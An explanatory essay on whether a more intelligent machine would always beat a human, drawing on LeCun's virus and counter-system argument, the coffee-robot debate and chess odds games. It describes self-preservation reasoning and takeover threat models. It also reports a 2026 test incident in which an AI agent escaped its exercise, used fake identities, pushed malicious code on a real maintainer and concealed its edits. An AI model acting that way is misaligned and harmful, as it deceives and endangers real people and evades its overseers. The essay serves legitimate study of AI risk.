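# Would a more intelligent machine always defeat a human? The virus analogy and the case for specialised counter-systems

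## The argument and where it comes from

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a machine more intelligent than a person would always defeat that person. The question matters because many scenarios of an AI takeover assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would win any conflict with humans. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who led AI research at Facebook when he took up the question, argues that greater intelligence would not always be enough to win. He points out that a virus can kill a human being despite having essentially no intelligence. He adds that if a highly intelligent machine did turn on people, they could build a second machine solely to stop it, and that the second machine would win because specialised machines beat general ones.

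### The terms

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the capacity to gain knowledge and skills and to use them towards a goal. The definition does not specify the goal, so a very intelligent system could have a trivial aim, or one that somebody else chose for it.

General intelligence is the ability to perform or learn a wide range of tasks. Most adults have it in the ordinary sense, since the same person can cook, drive, argue about politics and pick up a new card game in an evening. Researchers call a machine with this ability an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. LeCun's earlier statements use "general" in this sense, but he has since turned against the word. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that even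 human intelligence is not general.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that could do most of what people do, about as well as they do, would be general but not superintelligent.

A specialised system, or narrow system, performs one task or a narrow set of tasks. The standard example is a chess program, which may play better than any human but be unable to do anything else. A counter-system, such as LeCun's second machine, is a specialised system whose only purpose is to stop another system.

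Computing resources are the processors, memory and electricity available to a program, and the time it has to use them. Most modern AI systems need these resources for training, during which a program adjusts its internal numbers over many examples or practice attempts until its results improve, and again whenever the trained program runs.

### From a joke to a claim

LeCun first proposed the counter-system in a Facebook post in early 2016, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes in full. He put the post between mock computer tags that read "not being really serious", but began with an opinion he had often expressed seriously, that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and in any case decades away. He said it would take a string of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

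LeCun then argued that people worried about a malevolent AGI could be reassured. Engineers already knew how to build machines with superhuman ability in narrow domains, he wrote. A $30 toy could beat most of its buyers at chess, and other programs could pick one face out of millions or name obscure species of plants. Nobody knew how to build an AGI. If somebody did one day build a malevolent one, the remedy would be a narrow AI whose only expertise was in destroying it. Given the same computational resources, the narrow AI would be much better at attacking than the AGI would be at defending itself, because it could spend everything it had on the fight while the AGI would have to keep some of its resources for taking over the world.

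Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, had to guess how much of this was a joke. He assumed that only the narrow-AI proposal was, so he set it aside and answered the rest. He wrote that he knew of nobody who feared a malevolent machine, and that the fear was of a machine that harms people incidentally while pursuing some other goal. A "rogue" machine in the proposal is therefore best understood as one that acts against people for any reason, malicious or not.

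Two years later, LeCun made the argument without labelling it a joke, in an interview for Martin Ford's book of conversations with leading AI researchers, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Ford asked him about a "fast takeoff", in which a machine improves itself so quickly that humans soon look like mice or insects beside it. LeCun said he did not believe in it at all, because every physical process eventually runs into limits. He added that even a machine far more intelligent than a single human need not be "completely superior to a single human". Viruses, he argued, are extremely stupid, but they kill people because they are specialised to do so. In the same way, people who could build an AGI could probably also build a more specialised intelligence to destroy it.

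The reason changed between 2016 and 2018. In 2016 the argument was that the AGI would be at a disadvantage because it had other things to do. By 2018 it was that more specialised machines are more efficient than general ones, as LeCun told Ford. Both reasons support the same conclusion, but one could be wrong even if the other is right.

### The coffee robot

The best-known version dates from a 2019 Facebook discussion, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. It began when LeCun shared *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he and Zador had published on 26 September that year. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that animals evolved a survival instinct, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection and have no such instinct unless somebody builds it in.

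Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and leading voice on AI risk, replied with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has no instincts or emotions, and its only reward comes from delivering the coffee. A human nearby might switch it off, and it cannot fetch coffee when it is off, so anything that keeps it on helps it do its job. This pattern is called instrumental convergence. Systems with very different final goals tend to share certain intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, because those help with almost any final goal.

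Russell claimed that the point was simple mathematics, and a short calculation supports him for the case he described. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the human switches the robot off before it delivers with probability *p*. If the robot ignores the human, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it first presses a button that always disables the human and carries no penalty, its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button is the better choice whenever *p* is above zero.

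Zador attacked the assumption that pressing the button carries no risk for the robot. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, killing a human is risky because other humans will retaliate. They might also build "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots, whose sole aim would be to prevent other robots from killing people. Let *c* be the probability that pressing the button brings on a response that stops the delivery. The robot does better by pressing only if *c* is smaller than *p*, and protector robots would make *c* large. Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to stay on, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

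Russell was unmoved, because his claim was about the problem as he had defined it, and changing the problem did not refute it. The force field would also have produced one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid, a robot that nobody can ever switch off.

LeCun's own reply to the coffee robot was a list of five points:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
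- Nobody sensible would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Designers would also include a way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appears, much as laws and education do for humans.
- Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
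- A second machine, designed solely to neutralise the first, "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones".

The first three points are about keeping a machine from going rogue, and the last two are about defeating one that already has. LeCun described the list as escalating solutions, so the counter-system is a last resort in a plan he expects to succeed much earlier, which may be why he spent so few words on it. Most of the thread is about whether the earlier safeguards would work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated much of the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of getting a machine's objectives right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. LeCun's counter-system is meant to deal with that risk. Russell found the idea of armed guard robots terrifying,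 and Bengio said the guards might go wrong too. LeCun answered that such systems would be more like a police force than an army, with jurisdiction only over machines.

LeCun later returned to the police comparison without requiring the police to be specialised. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), he predicted that many groups would build intelligent systems and that some of these would be safe and controllable. If another system went rogue, people could send the good ones against it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". This version depends on there being many good systems and on no rogue system getting far ahead of them. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes an even less specific argument in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), that benevolent AI, under proper regulation, is the protection against malevolent AI.

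Kaplan was writing the day after news broke that an OpenAI model had left its supposedly secure test environment and taken information from another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test. Kaplan found the episode reassuring because the model went on to finish its assigned task and adopted no goals of its own.

### The argument in three claims

The 2019 list is the boldest statement of LeCun's view. Its last two points contain three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

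1. **Greater intelligence does not guarantee victory.** Any machine is a physical object with physical needs, and an opponent can attack those however intelligent the machine is.
2. **An attacker needs little intelligence.** A virus has next to none and can kill a human being.
3. **With matched resources, a purpose-built machine wins every time.** If a counter-system has computing power similar to its target's, it will neutralise the target, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

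The first two claims are about what can happen. One clear case of a much less intelligent attacker beating a more intelligent victim would establish them, and LeCun offers the virus as that case. The third claim is about what will happen, and it contains the words "every time" and "always". It also has two parts, and either could be true without the other. One is a general rule about specialised and general machines, which could be tested on any task where both compete. The other applies the rule to a fight, in which each side is trying to disable the other. The rule might hold for chess or image recognition but fail in a fight. Even if the rule were false, the counter-system might still win for the reason LeCun gave in 2016, that its target has other things to do.

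LeCun does not specify whether his condition of matched resources requires the two machines to have similar computing power for training, while they run, or both. The condition covers only computing power, not other advantages such as weapons, money, access to networks or a head start. Zador, by contrast, required his protector robots to be at least as well armed as the machines they guard against.

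LeCun's comparison is easy to misread because the human stands for the superintelligent machine, and the virus for whatever people might use against it. Like the human, the machine is intelligent and complicated, and has a body that can fail. In the 2019 version, the virus stood for a crude physical attack that takes no great intelligence. In the interview with Ford, it was also an example of a specialist, so it supported the case for a counter-system too. Both versions are meant to reassure us that our side could win despite having less intelligence.

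Later readers often reverse the analogy, so that the human stands for humanity and the virus for the AI. Bengio does this in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, arguing that an AI would not have to be better than people at everything to have a catastrophic impact, since even a virus, which he calls the least intelligent entity, could destroy humanity. LeCun starts from the same fact about viruses but infers that people could stop a machine more intelligent than themselves.

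## What it means to be sure of beating one person

LeCun told Ford that a far more intelligent machine need not be "completely superior" to one person. Whether he was right depends on what "superior" means, and people who argue about AI takeover use the idea in at least four ways.

### Four kinds of superiority

- Broad superiority means being better at most tasks.
- A winning record means beating an opponent more often than not.
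- Decisive superiority is an advantage so large that one side wins almost regardless of what the other does.
- A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder take control of the whole world.

A person or machine that is better at most tasks can still lose a contest that depends on one of the few tasks at which it is worse. Someone who beats their neighbour at arithmetic, languages and cooking will still lose at arm-wrestling if the neighbour has the stronger arm. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued that machines were already close to being better than people at most tasks. He wrote that an agent combining the programs of the time for translation, games, art and so on would outperform any person on average across all possible problems, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole". Even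 so, few people in 2020 would have expected that agent to win a physical fight against a person.

A winning record does not establish decisive superiority either. A backgammon player who wins 60% of games against a rival has about a 97% chance of winning most of a hundred games, but still has a 40% chance of losing any single game. That is a serious risk if they play only once and their lives depend on it. A record also depends on who the opponents were. Someone who always plays rock will win most games of rock-paper-scissors in a town where most people play scissors, but will lose to anyone who plays paper.

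Decisive superiority over any one person does not give a machine a decisive strategic advantage over everybody. A tank will beat any unarmed person who stands in front of it, but one tank cannot conquer a country, because it needs fuel and its crew needs sleep. Suppose a machine beats any given person 999 times out of 1,000. If it had to fight 1,000 people separately and any defeat was final, it would win every fight only about 37% of the time. Against 10,000 people, it would do so less than once in 20,000 attempts. Real conflicts differ from this calculation because the outcomes depend on one another, a defeat may not be final, and a machine that wins early may use what it gains to win later.

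Power over a society does not guarantee a quick victory over each person in it. The United States could overpower most countries, but it took nearly ten years to find Osama bin Laden.

LeCun's virus example is evidence against a machine's decisive superiority over one person, but most of the people he disagrees with are worried about AI dominating humanity as a whole. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites both Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for scenarios in which an AI quickly gains such dominance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could be right about this even if LeCun is right about a single person.

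### Intelligence and the means to use it

An intelligence can hurt people only if it can affect the world. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, bases his argument on this in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). He distinguishes the central system, which is the intelligence itself, from the peripheral systems, which are its means of action, such as weapons, laboratories and computer networks. He compares a machine without peripheral systems to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who may be fully conscious but cannot move or speak.

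Sotos counts words as a peripheral system because they can change the physical world. His example is Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped bring about the American Revolution. By contrast, a large asteroid has no intelligence but could still end civilisation. Joseph Stalin was not a superintelligence, but his control of the Soviet security apparatus allowed him to have about a million people killed in 1937 and 1938. Sotos writes that the same brain could not have done this in Switzerland.

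He concludes that the danger lies mainly in the peripheral systems. A new superintelligence would have to start with the ones that already exist, and malicious people with narrow software could misuse those first. (He also tries to calculate how little risk a superintelligence would add.)

So a machine could be vulnerable even after it had worked out how to win. Sotos imagines one that becomes superintelligent within minutes and immediately devises a perfect plan. The plan might need seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, or the DNA sequence of every human being. However clever the machine is, it has to wait for these things to exist. Sotos calls this delay a "vulnerability window", during which people who have prepared could still stop the plan.

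The delay before a machine can act helps people only if they notice the threat. A machine that hid its plan could remain safe for most of that time. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the AI builds its weapons secretly until it is ready to strike.

An obvious reply to Sotos is that a capable system could acquire the means it lacks. It could earn money by selling software, then rent computers or pay a laboratory. It could borrow, or break into other people's systems. It could also persuade people to help, and if words are a means of action, any AI that people talk to has at least one from the start. Sotos himself recounts a scenario of Bostrom's in which a superintelligence designs a deadly microbe, then recruits or deceives human accomplices who obtain the supplies and make it.

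Sotos would answer that people should make the dangerous systems hard for anyone to misuse. He notes that the United States has spent decades on safeguards against an unauthorised nuclear launch, while the systems that supply food, water and energy are connected to the internet without anything similar. Such safeguards seem sensible, and they would make it slower and riskier for a machine to acquire the means to attack. How much slower depends on the target. Sotos's examples of what a machine might lack are all things needed to attack everyone at once. Ruining or killing one particular person might take only a stolen password or a hired criminal, so the window before a machine could do so might be very short.

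### How sure the stronger side can be

The case for near-certain victory often starts with chess. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky, asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is a highly intelligent player. A weak player cannot predict Kasparov's moves and can only guess the ones that look best to them, as they would for an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky answers that the belief predicts the game's result. An onlooker can be confident that Kasparov will steer the game into a winning position without knowing which position it will be.

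The same reasoning applies to a person losing to a modern chess engine, who cannot describe the moves that will beat them. This answers a common objection to takeover scenarios, that nobody can describe a convincing way for the machine to win.

Confidence that a chess engine will beat a person comes from a large record of games, played under fixed rules with equal pieces. Nobody has such a record for fights between people and superintelligent machines. Equal pieces matter too, as shown by handicap games, in which the stronger player starts without some of them. Yudkowsky's example also involves only one opponent, who has to sit at the board and take turns. A machine trying to beat a society would face many opponents, who could change the rules or switch off the power.

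Speed gives the machine another advantage. Computers work on timescales of microseconds, and one that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would do about 27 years of human thinking in a day. This would overwhelm one person in any contest that thinking can settle, such as finding a flaw in their bank's software. Speed would help less when the machine had to wait for a delivery or for cells to grow. A society has more minds but takes longer to agree on what to do, so a fast machine might finish before the government had met to discuss a response.

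Copying matters more against a society than against one person. Anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of a program, and the program might arrange this for itself. A single human would then face many opponents instead of one. Copies would also reduce humanity's advantage in numbers, which made the 10,000 fights above look hopeless for the machine. Some of that advantage would remain, because an attack that worked on one copy would probably work on the rest.

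The best-known example on the other side is a cat. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and devote his career to feline motivation, but if the cat did not want to go in, he could do nothing. Cegłowski expected people to object that he was taking advantage of Hawking's disability. He replied that an AI would at first have no body either, and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. He added a version with Albert Einstein, who could use his arms but would have to resort to brute force, and thought the cat would do pretty well.

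The example of Hawking and the cat is evidence against the idea that a more intelligent being can always get its way with a less intelligent one by thinking alone. It is less useful as an argument about a machine that has other ways to act. Hawking had assistants, and any of them could have picked up the cat. People also understand language, so unlike cats they are open to threats, bribes and lies. Above all, the example is about a single cat, while cats as a species live largely where people let them, and people decide whether many of them breed.

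One of Cegłowski's examples is about groups. In the 1930s the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were troubling farmers, but the birds scattered and the soldiers failed. He told it as a joke, but it shows that a group with far more intelligence and better weapons can fail against animals. It does not show that the emus could have won against a country that really needed to be rid of them. The soldiers could go home with Australia losing little, and the country went on to use bounties and fences.

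Luck helps the weaker side most in a single encounter. A person might survive because a server failed or a message went to the wrong address. A long campaign against a society would average out some of this luck, but it would also expose the machine to more chances of a rare accident it could not recover from.

Prediction has limits that intelligence cannot remove. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast useful for only about ten more days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. A superintelligence that tried to plan every step of a war would face the same problem, whether it was predicting one stubborn person or the reactions of a whole country. But as Yudkowsky points out, a strong chess player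 does not need to predict every move, only to keep choosing well as the game develops. The limits of prediction therefore matter most for a plan that the machine cannot revise once it has begun.

### A proof that no machine is unbeatable

Mehmet Ismail, who works on political economy at King's College London, tried to settle a version of the question mathematically. His *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022) set out to prove that, under three assumptions, a superhuman general intelligence cannot exist.

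His definition of superhuman concerns two-player games in which each side can see every move made so far, and the players swap roles so that neither benefits from going first. One player outperforms the other if their expected payoff is higher. To count as superhuman, a machine must outperform a representative human in at least one game, and the human must not outperform it in any. Experts must also judge the machine's strategy in every game to be no worse than the average human's.

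Ismail then makes these assumptions about the human:

- Access: the human can read and copy the machine's source code, and so knows its strategy.
- Rationality: the human picks whatever strategy gives the highest expected payoff against it.
- Freedom of the Mind: the machine cannot copy the human's brain or otherwise predict what the human will do.

Together, these let the human predict the machine's moves without the machine being able to predict theirs. Ismail uses the centipede game, where this puts the machine at a serious disadvantage. Two players take turns either stopping the game or letting it continue. Continuing increases the total payoff, but the other player may then stop the game and take the larger share.

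In a four-turn version, whoever stops on turn *t* gets *t* + 1 dollars, and the other player gets *t* − 1. If nobody stops, the first player gets 6 dollars and the second gets 4, as if the first player had stopped on a fifth turn.

| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| First player stops on turn 1 | $2 | $0 |
| Second player stops on turn 2 | $1 | $3 |
| First player stops on turn 3 | $4 | $2 |
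| Second player stops on turn 4 | $3 | $5 |
| Nobody stops | $6 | $4 |

On turn 4, the second player gets $5 by stopping and $4 by continuing, so they should stop. The first player can foresee this and should stop on turn 3, for $4 rather than $3. By the same reasoning, the second player should stop on turn 2, and so the first player should stop on turn 1. Each player would then be responding as well as possible to the other, but they would share only $2.

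Suppose the machine goes first and is programmed to stop on turn 3. The human reads the code and stops on turn 2, winning $3 to $1. When they swap roles, the machine is programmed to stop on turn 4, so the human stops on turn 3 and wins $4 to $2. The machine can prevent this by always stopping at the first opportunity, but then neither side outperforms the other. In experiments with long centipede games, most people do not stop at their first opportunity, and they earn more as a result. The machine's strategy would therefore perform below average and fail another part of Ismail's definition.

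The argument is less secure if the machine makes random choices. Ismail claims that the human still comes out ahead as long as the machine is not too likely to stop on the first turn, but this is not always true with payoffs like those in the table. Take a ten-turn version in which the machine has a 20% chance of stopping on each of its turns. The human can learn the odds from the code, but not when the machine will stop. The human maximises their expected payoff by never stopping if they move first, and by stopping only on the last turn if they move second. The machine then stops first about 67% of the time, whoever moves first, and each time it gets $2 more than the human. This can happen because a rational player in Ismail's sense maximises their own payoff rather than their chance of finishing ahead.

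Even a flawless proof would reveal little about a real conflict. Ismail acknowledges that without Access, the human might guess wrong and a superhuman machine could exist. Access is a strong assumption, because someone who had the complete code of a modern AI system would still need a very large computer to find out what it would do, and a hostile machine would have no reason to hand over its code. The definition is also so strict that a machine could fail it by losing a few dollars at the centipede game and still be able to take over a country. At most, the theorem would rule out decisive superiority in every game against one ideally informed person. It doesn't show whether a society could defend itself, and on that question Ismail only advises keeping AI research widely accessible and AI systems away from human brains.

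### People who have faced general models

Experiments on persuasion offer some direct evidence about contests between one person and a general model. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human.

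In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The 1,242 participants included these persuaders and the quiz-takers they tried to steer towards particular answers, some of them wrong. Quiz-takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the paid humans 59.9%.

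A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, measured how far 19 models shifted the opinions of 76,977 participants across 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up shifted opinions by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective.

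These are winning records, some of them impressive, but none comes near decisive superiority. In the quiz, Claude failed in about a third of its attempts, even though participants had very little to lose by going along with it. Moving someone's opinion on a scale is also much easier than getting them to hand over a password. But the conversations were short, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the results may understate what a current model could do with more time.

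An incident in July 2026 involved a stronger model and higher stakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving AI agents a hacking challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in nine of the model's 43 runs.

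In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

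The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI staff stopped the runs within an hour of discovering what was happening, after the model's use of the anonymity network Tor set off an alert.

A person with ordinary caution resisted one of the strongest general models of the time. This supports LeCun's view, but it is a single case, and the maintainer's position was easy to defend because it only required saying no. The model was trying to solve its challenge, and AISI could not tell how far it believed the situation was a fictional test. The outcome did not much reassure AISI, which wrote that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance rather than on any technical barrier.

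The incident also supports the reply to Sotos. Mythos 5 started with only an internet connection, created its own false identities and contacted the maintainer without an introduction. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents, running separately, found and used them.

Strong evidence that the target was a real person would not necessarily have stopped the model either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. When they added a section with instructions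 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This kind of persistence matters because an attacker may not need to beat any particular person. If each maintainer had a 98% chance of refusing, a machine that approached 50 of them independently would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one who agreed. A society's large population makes it harder to overpower but also gives a machine more people to try.

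## How much skill can make up for lost resources: chess with missing pieces

In the persuasion experiments and the AISI incident, nobody could separate the models' capability from their resources. Chess players can separate the two because they have a precise measure of skill and can change either side's resources by removing pieces before the game starts. These handicap games, called games at odds, show roughly how much extra material a weaker player needs to win.

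Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9. Each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king, whose loss ends the game.

### Measuring the gap in skill

The measure of skill is the Elo rating, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a player whose opponent is rated *D* points higher, the expected score per game is:

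*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

The expected score is a half when the ratings are equal (*D* = 0) and 1/11, or about 9%, when the opponent is 400 points stronger.

An amateur rated 1100 is 2,449 points below Stockfish 14, a chess program (or engine) with an estimated rating of 3549. Dividing that gap by 400 gives about 6.12, and ten to the power of 6.12 is about 1.3 million, so the amateur can expect about one point from 1.3 million games. Against Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, rated 2853, the same amateur could expect about one point from 24,000 games.

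Nobody has played enough games to check numbers this small, and the formula is crude when the gap is so wide. The amateur's real chance against Stockfish may be little more than the chance of running into a bug in the program.

The formula can also be used to work out a rating from a score. Someone who scores 76% against opponents rated 2000 has a performance rating of 2200 for those games, because that is the score expected of a player rated 2200.

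### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes how the blogger titotal, an amateur player, tried in 2023 to find out how many pieces the chess engine Stockfish would have to start without before titotal could beat it. Stockfish ran at the highest level offered by Lichess, a free chess site, with one second per move.

Starting without its queen, Stockfish won only one game out of ten, and that was after titotal carelessly lost a queen too. Titotal's strategy was to avoid serious mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible. At the start, titotal had 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. Once both sides had lost all their knights and bishops, the count would be 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and the engine would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

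When Stockfish played without two bishops, titotal lost, won, lost and won. Removing a rook helped far less, although a rook is worth only a point less than two bishops. titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win, a success rate of about 2%. A rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game, so titotal's extra rook was no use while Stockfish was building an advantage elsewhere. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

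By titotal's estimate, an extra queen let an 1100-rated amateur do as well against Stockfish as a 3900-rated player would with equal pieces. The queen was therefore worth about 2,800 rating points, which is roughly a world champion's rating.

titotal used the result to answer Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and argued that the amateur should simply expect to lose. An amateur with an extra queen can expect to win. If people discovered a rogue AI early, titotal argued, it might be far more intelligent than they were but have far fewer resources, and at some level of disadvantage no amount of intelligence would be enough. It would be hard to outthink a missile heading for the server farm. titotal added that a less intelligent AI under human control might be able to beat a more intelligent rogue one, which is close to LeCun's idea of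 a counter-system.

Human generals have often won when badly outnumbered, so titotal's post did not claim that 30% more people would be enough to win a war. War also involves secrets, new technology and betrayal, which do not exist in chess and would all favour the more intelligent side.

### Programs trained to play from behind

The experiment measured how well Stockfish plays without a queen, but Stockfish was built to play with one. It is far from the best possible player when it starts with missing pieces, even though it is rated about 700 points above Carlsen.

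Leela Chess Zero is a free engine that learned chess by playing against itself, using a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves. Its volunteer developers made versions for odds games, in which the engine starts with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches that are useful to compare because the human players had almost identical ratings. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara played ten fast games against a strong ordinary Leela network that started without a knight. The developers had turned on a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself, but Navara still won 6 games, drew 2 and lost 2. By December 2024, the developers had trained a network specially for odds games. Awonder Liang played it with the same handicap and won only 1 game out of 14, with 7 draws and 6 losses.

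The training was fairly simple. According to Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), the developers took an existing network and adjusted it on games in which that network, missing a knight, played an engine that imitated strong human players. The new network then played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial 18-game match, with 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds per move, and won 14 games and lost 2. Komodo Dragon, a leading conventional engine, had won 3 and lost 10 of its 21 games against grandmasters with the same handicap and similar time limits.

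Stronger players fared no better in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes for the whole game. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, reported in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Leela, playing without a knight, scored 8.5 out of 9 against Fabiano Caruana, a former challenger for the world title. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, who lost 14–2 when Leela was missing a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it was missing a rook. Without its queen, Leela drew a match with him at an even faster speed.

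The best evidence from slow games comes from a club in Jerusalem, where 17 people played against Leela on 29 November 2025, with Leela starting each game without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. The players competed for prize money, and they played in person, so the organisers could rule out cheating. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

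Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to 155 Elo points above the average opponent. The players' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed at 2321, about the level of a FIDE master, the title below international master and grandmaster. Against titled players it performed better, at 2417. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with scores above 90%.

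| Leela's missing piece | Opponents | Speed | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knight, ordinary network | Navara, March 2024 | Mostly blitz | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Knight, odds network | Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Knight, odds network | Liang, December 2024 | Mostly blitz | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Rook, odds network | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly blitz | 39 | 11 | 9 |
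| Rook, odds network | Club players and masters in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 minutes | 18 | 8 | 5 |

In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of 30 blitz games against Leela, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then gave the humans an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize with a score of 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. Nobody else managed an even score. In March, Kaufman announced a new challenge in which Leela would start without either knight.

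These results undermine titotal's numbers. The Elo formula gives Stockfish a performance rating of about 720 for its ten games without a queen. By late 2025, the Leela developers estimated that a human needed a rating of about 2400, close to international master level, to break even in blitz against Leela playing without a queen. Ten games are a small sample and blitz makes people play worse, but even after allowing generously for both, the two queenless engines differ by more than 1,000 points.

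titotal's general point survives. In Jerusalem, Leela without two knights managed only one win, three draws and one loss against much weaker players, and one of the draws came from a computer crash. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a blog post about Leela's online games, had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life and beat it on about the tenth attempt when it was missing both bishops and both knights. A large enough advantage still wins, but the amount people need depends heavily on whether the engine has learned to play from behind.

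### Perfect opponents and human ones

An engine such as Stockfish looks ahead by assuming that both sides will play the best moves it can find. This works well in an equal game against a strong opponent, but it can be a mistake in a lost position. Every move there loses against perfect replies, so the engine picks the one that looks least bad against them. It may trade pieces into a simple endgame that an amateur can win.

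In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman described a position where Leela could either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that was very hard to see. An ordinary engine would give up the rook, because a perfect opponent would find the mate. Kaufman thought that giving up the rook against a person was like resigning, while even a grandmaster might miss the mate.

An example with invented numbers shows why he was right. Suppose Leela's expected score is 5% if it gives up the rook. If it allows the mate instead, suppose the human has a 30% chance of finding it, and Leela's expected score is 50% if they miss it. The "worse" move of allowing the mate then has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, seven times that of giving up the rook.

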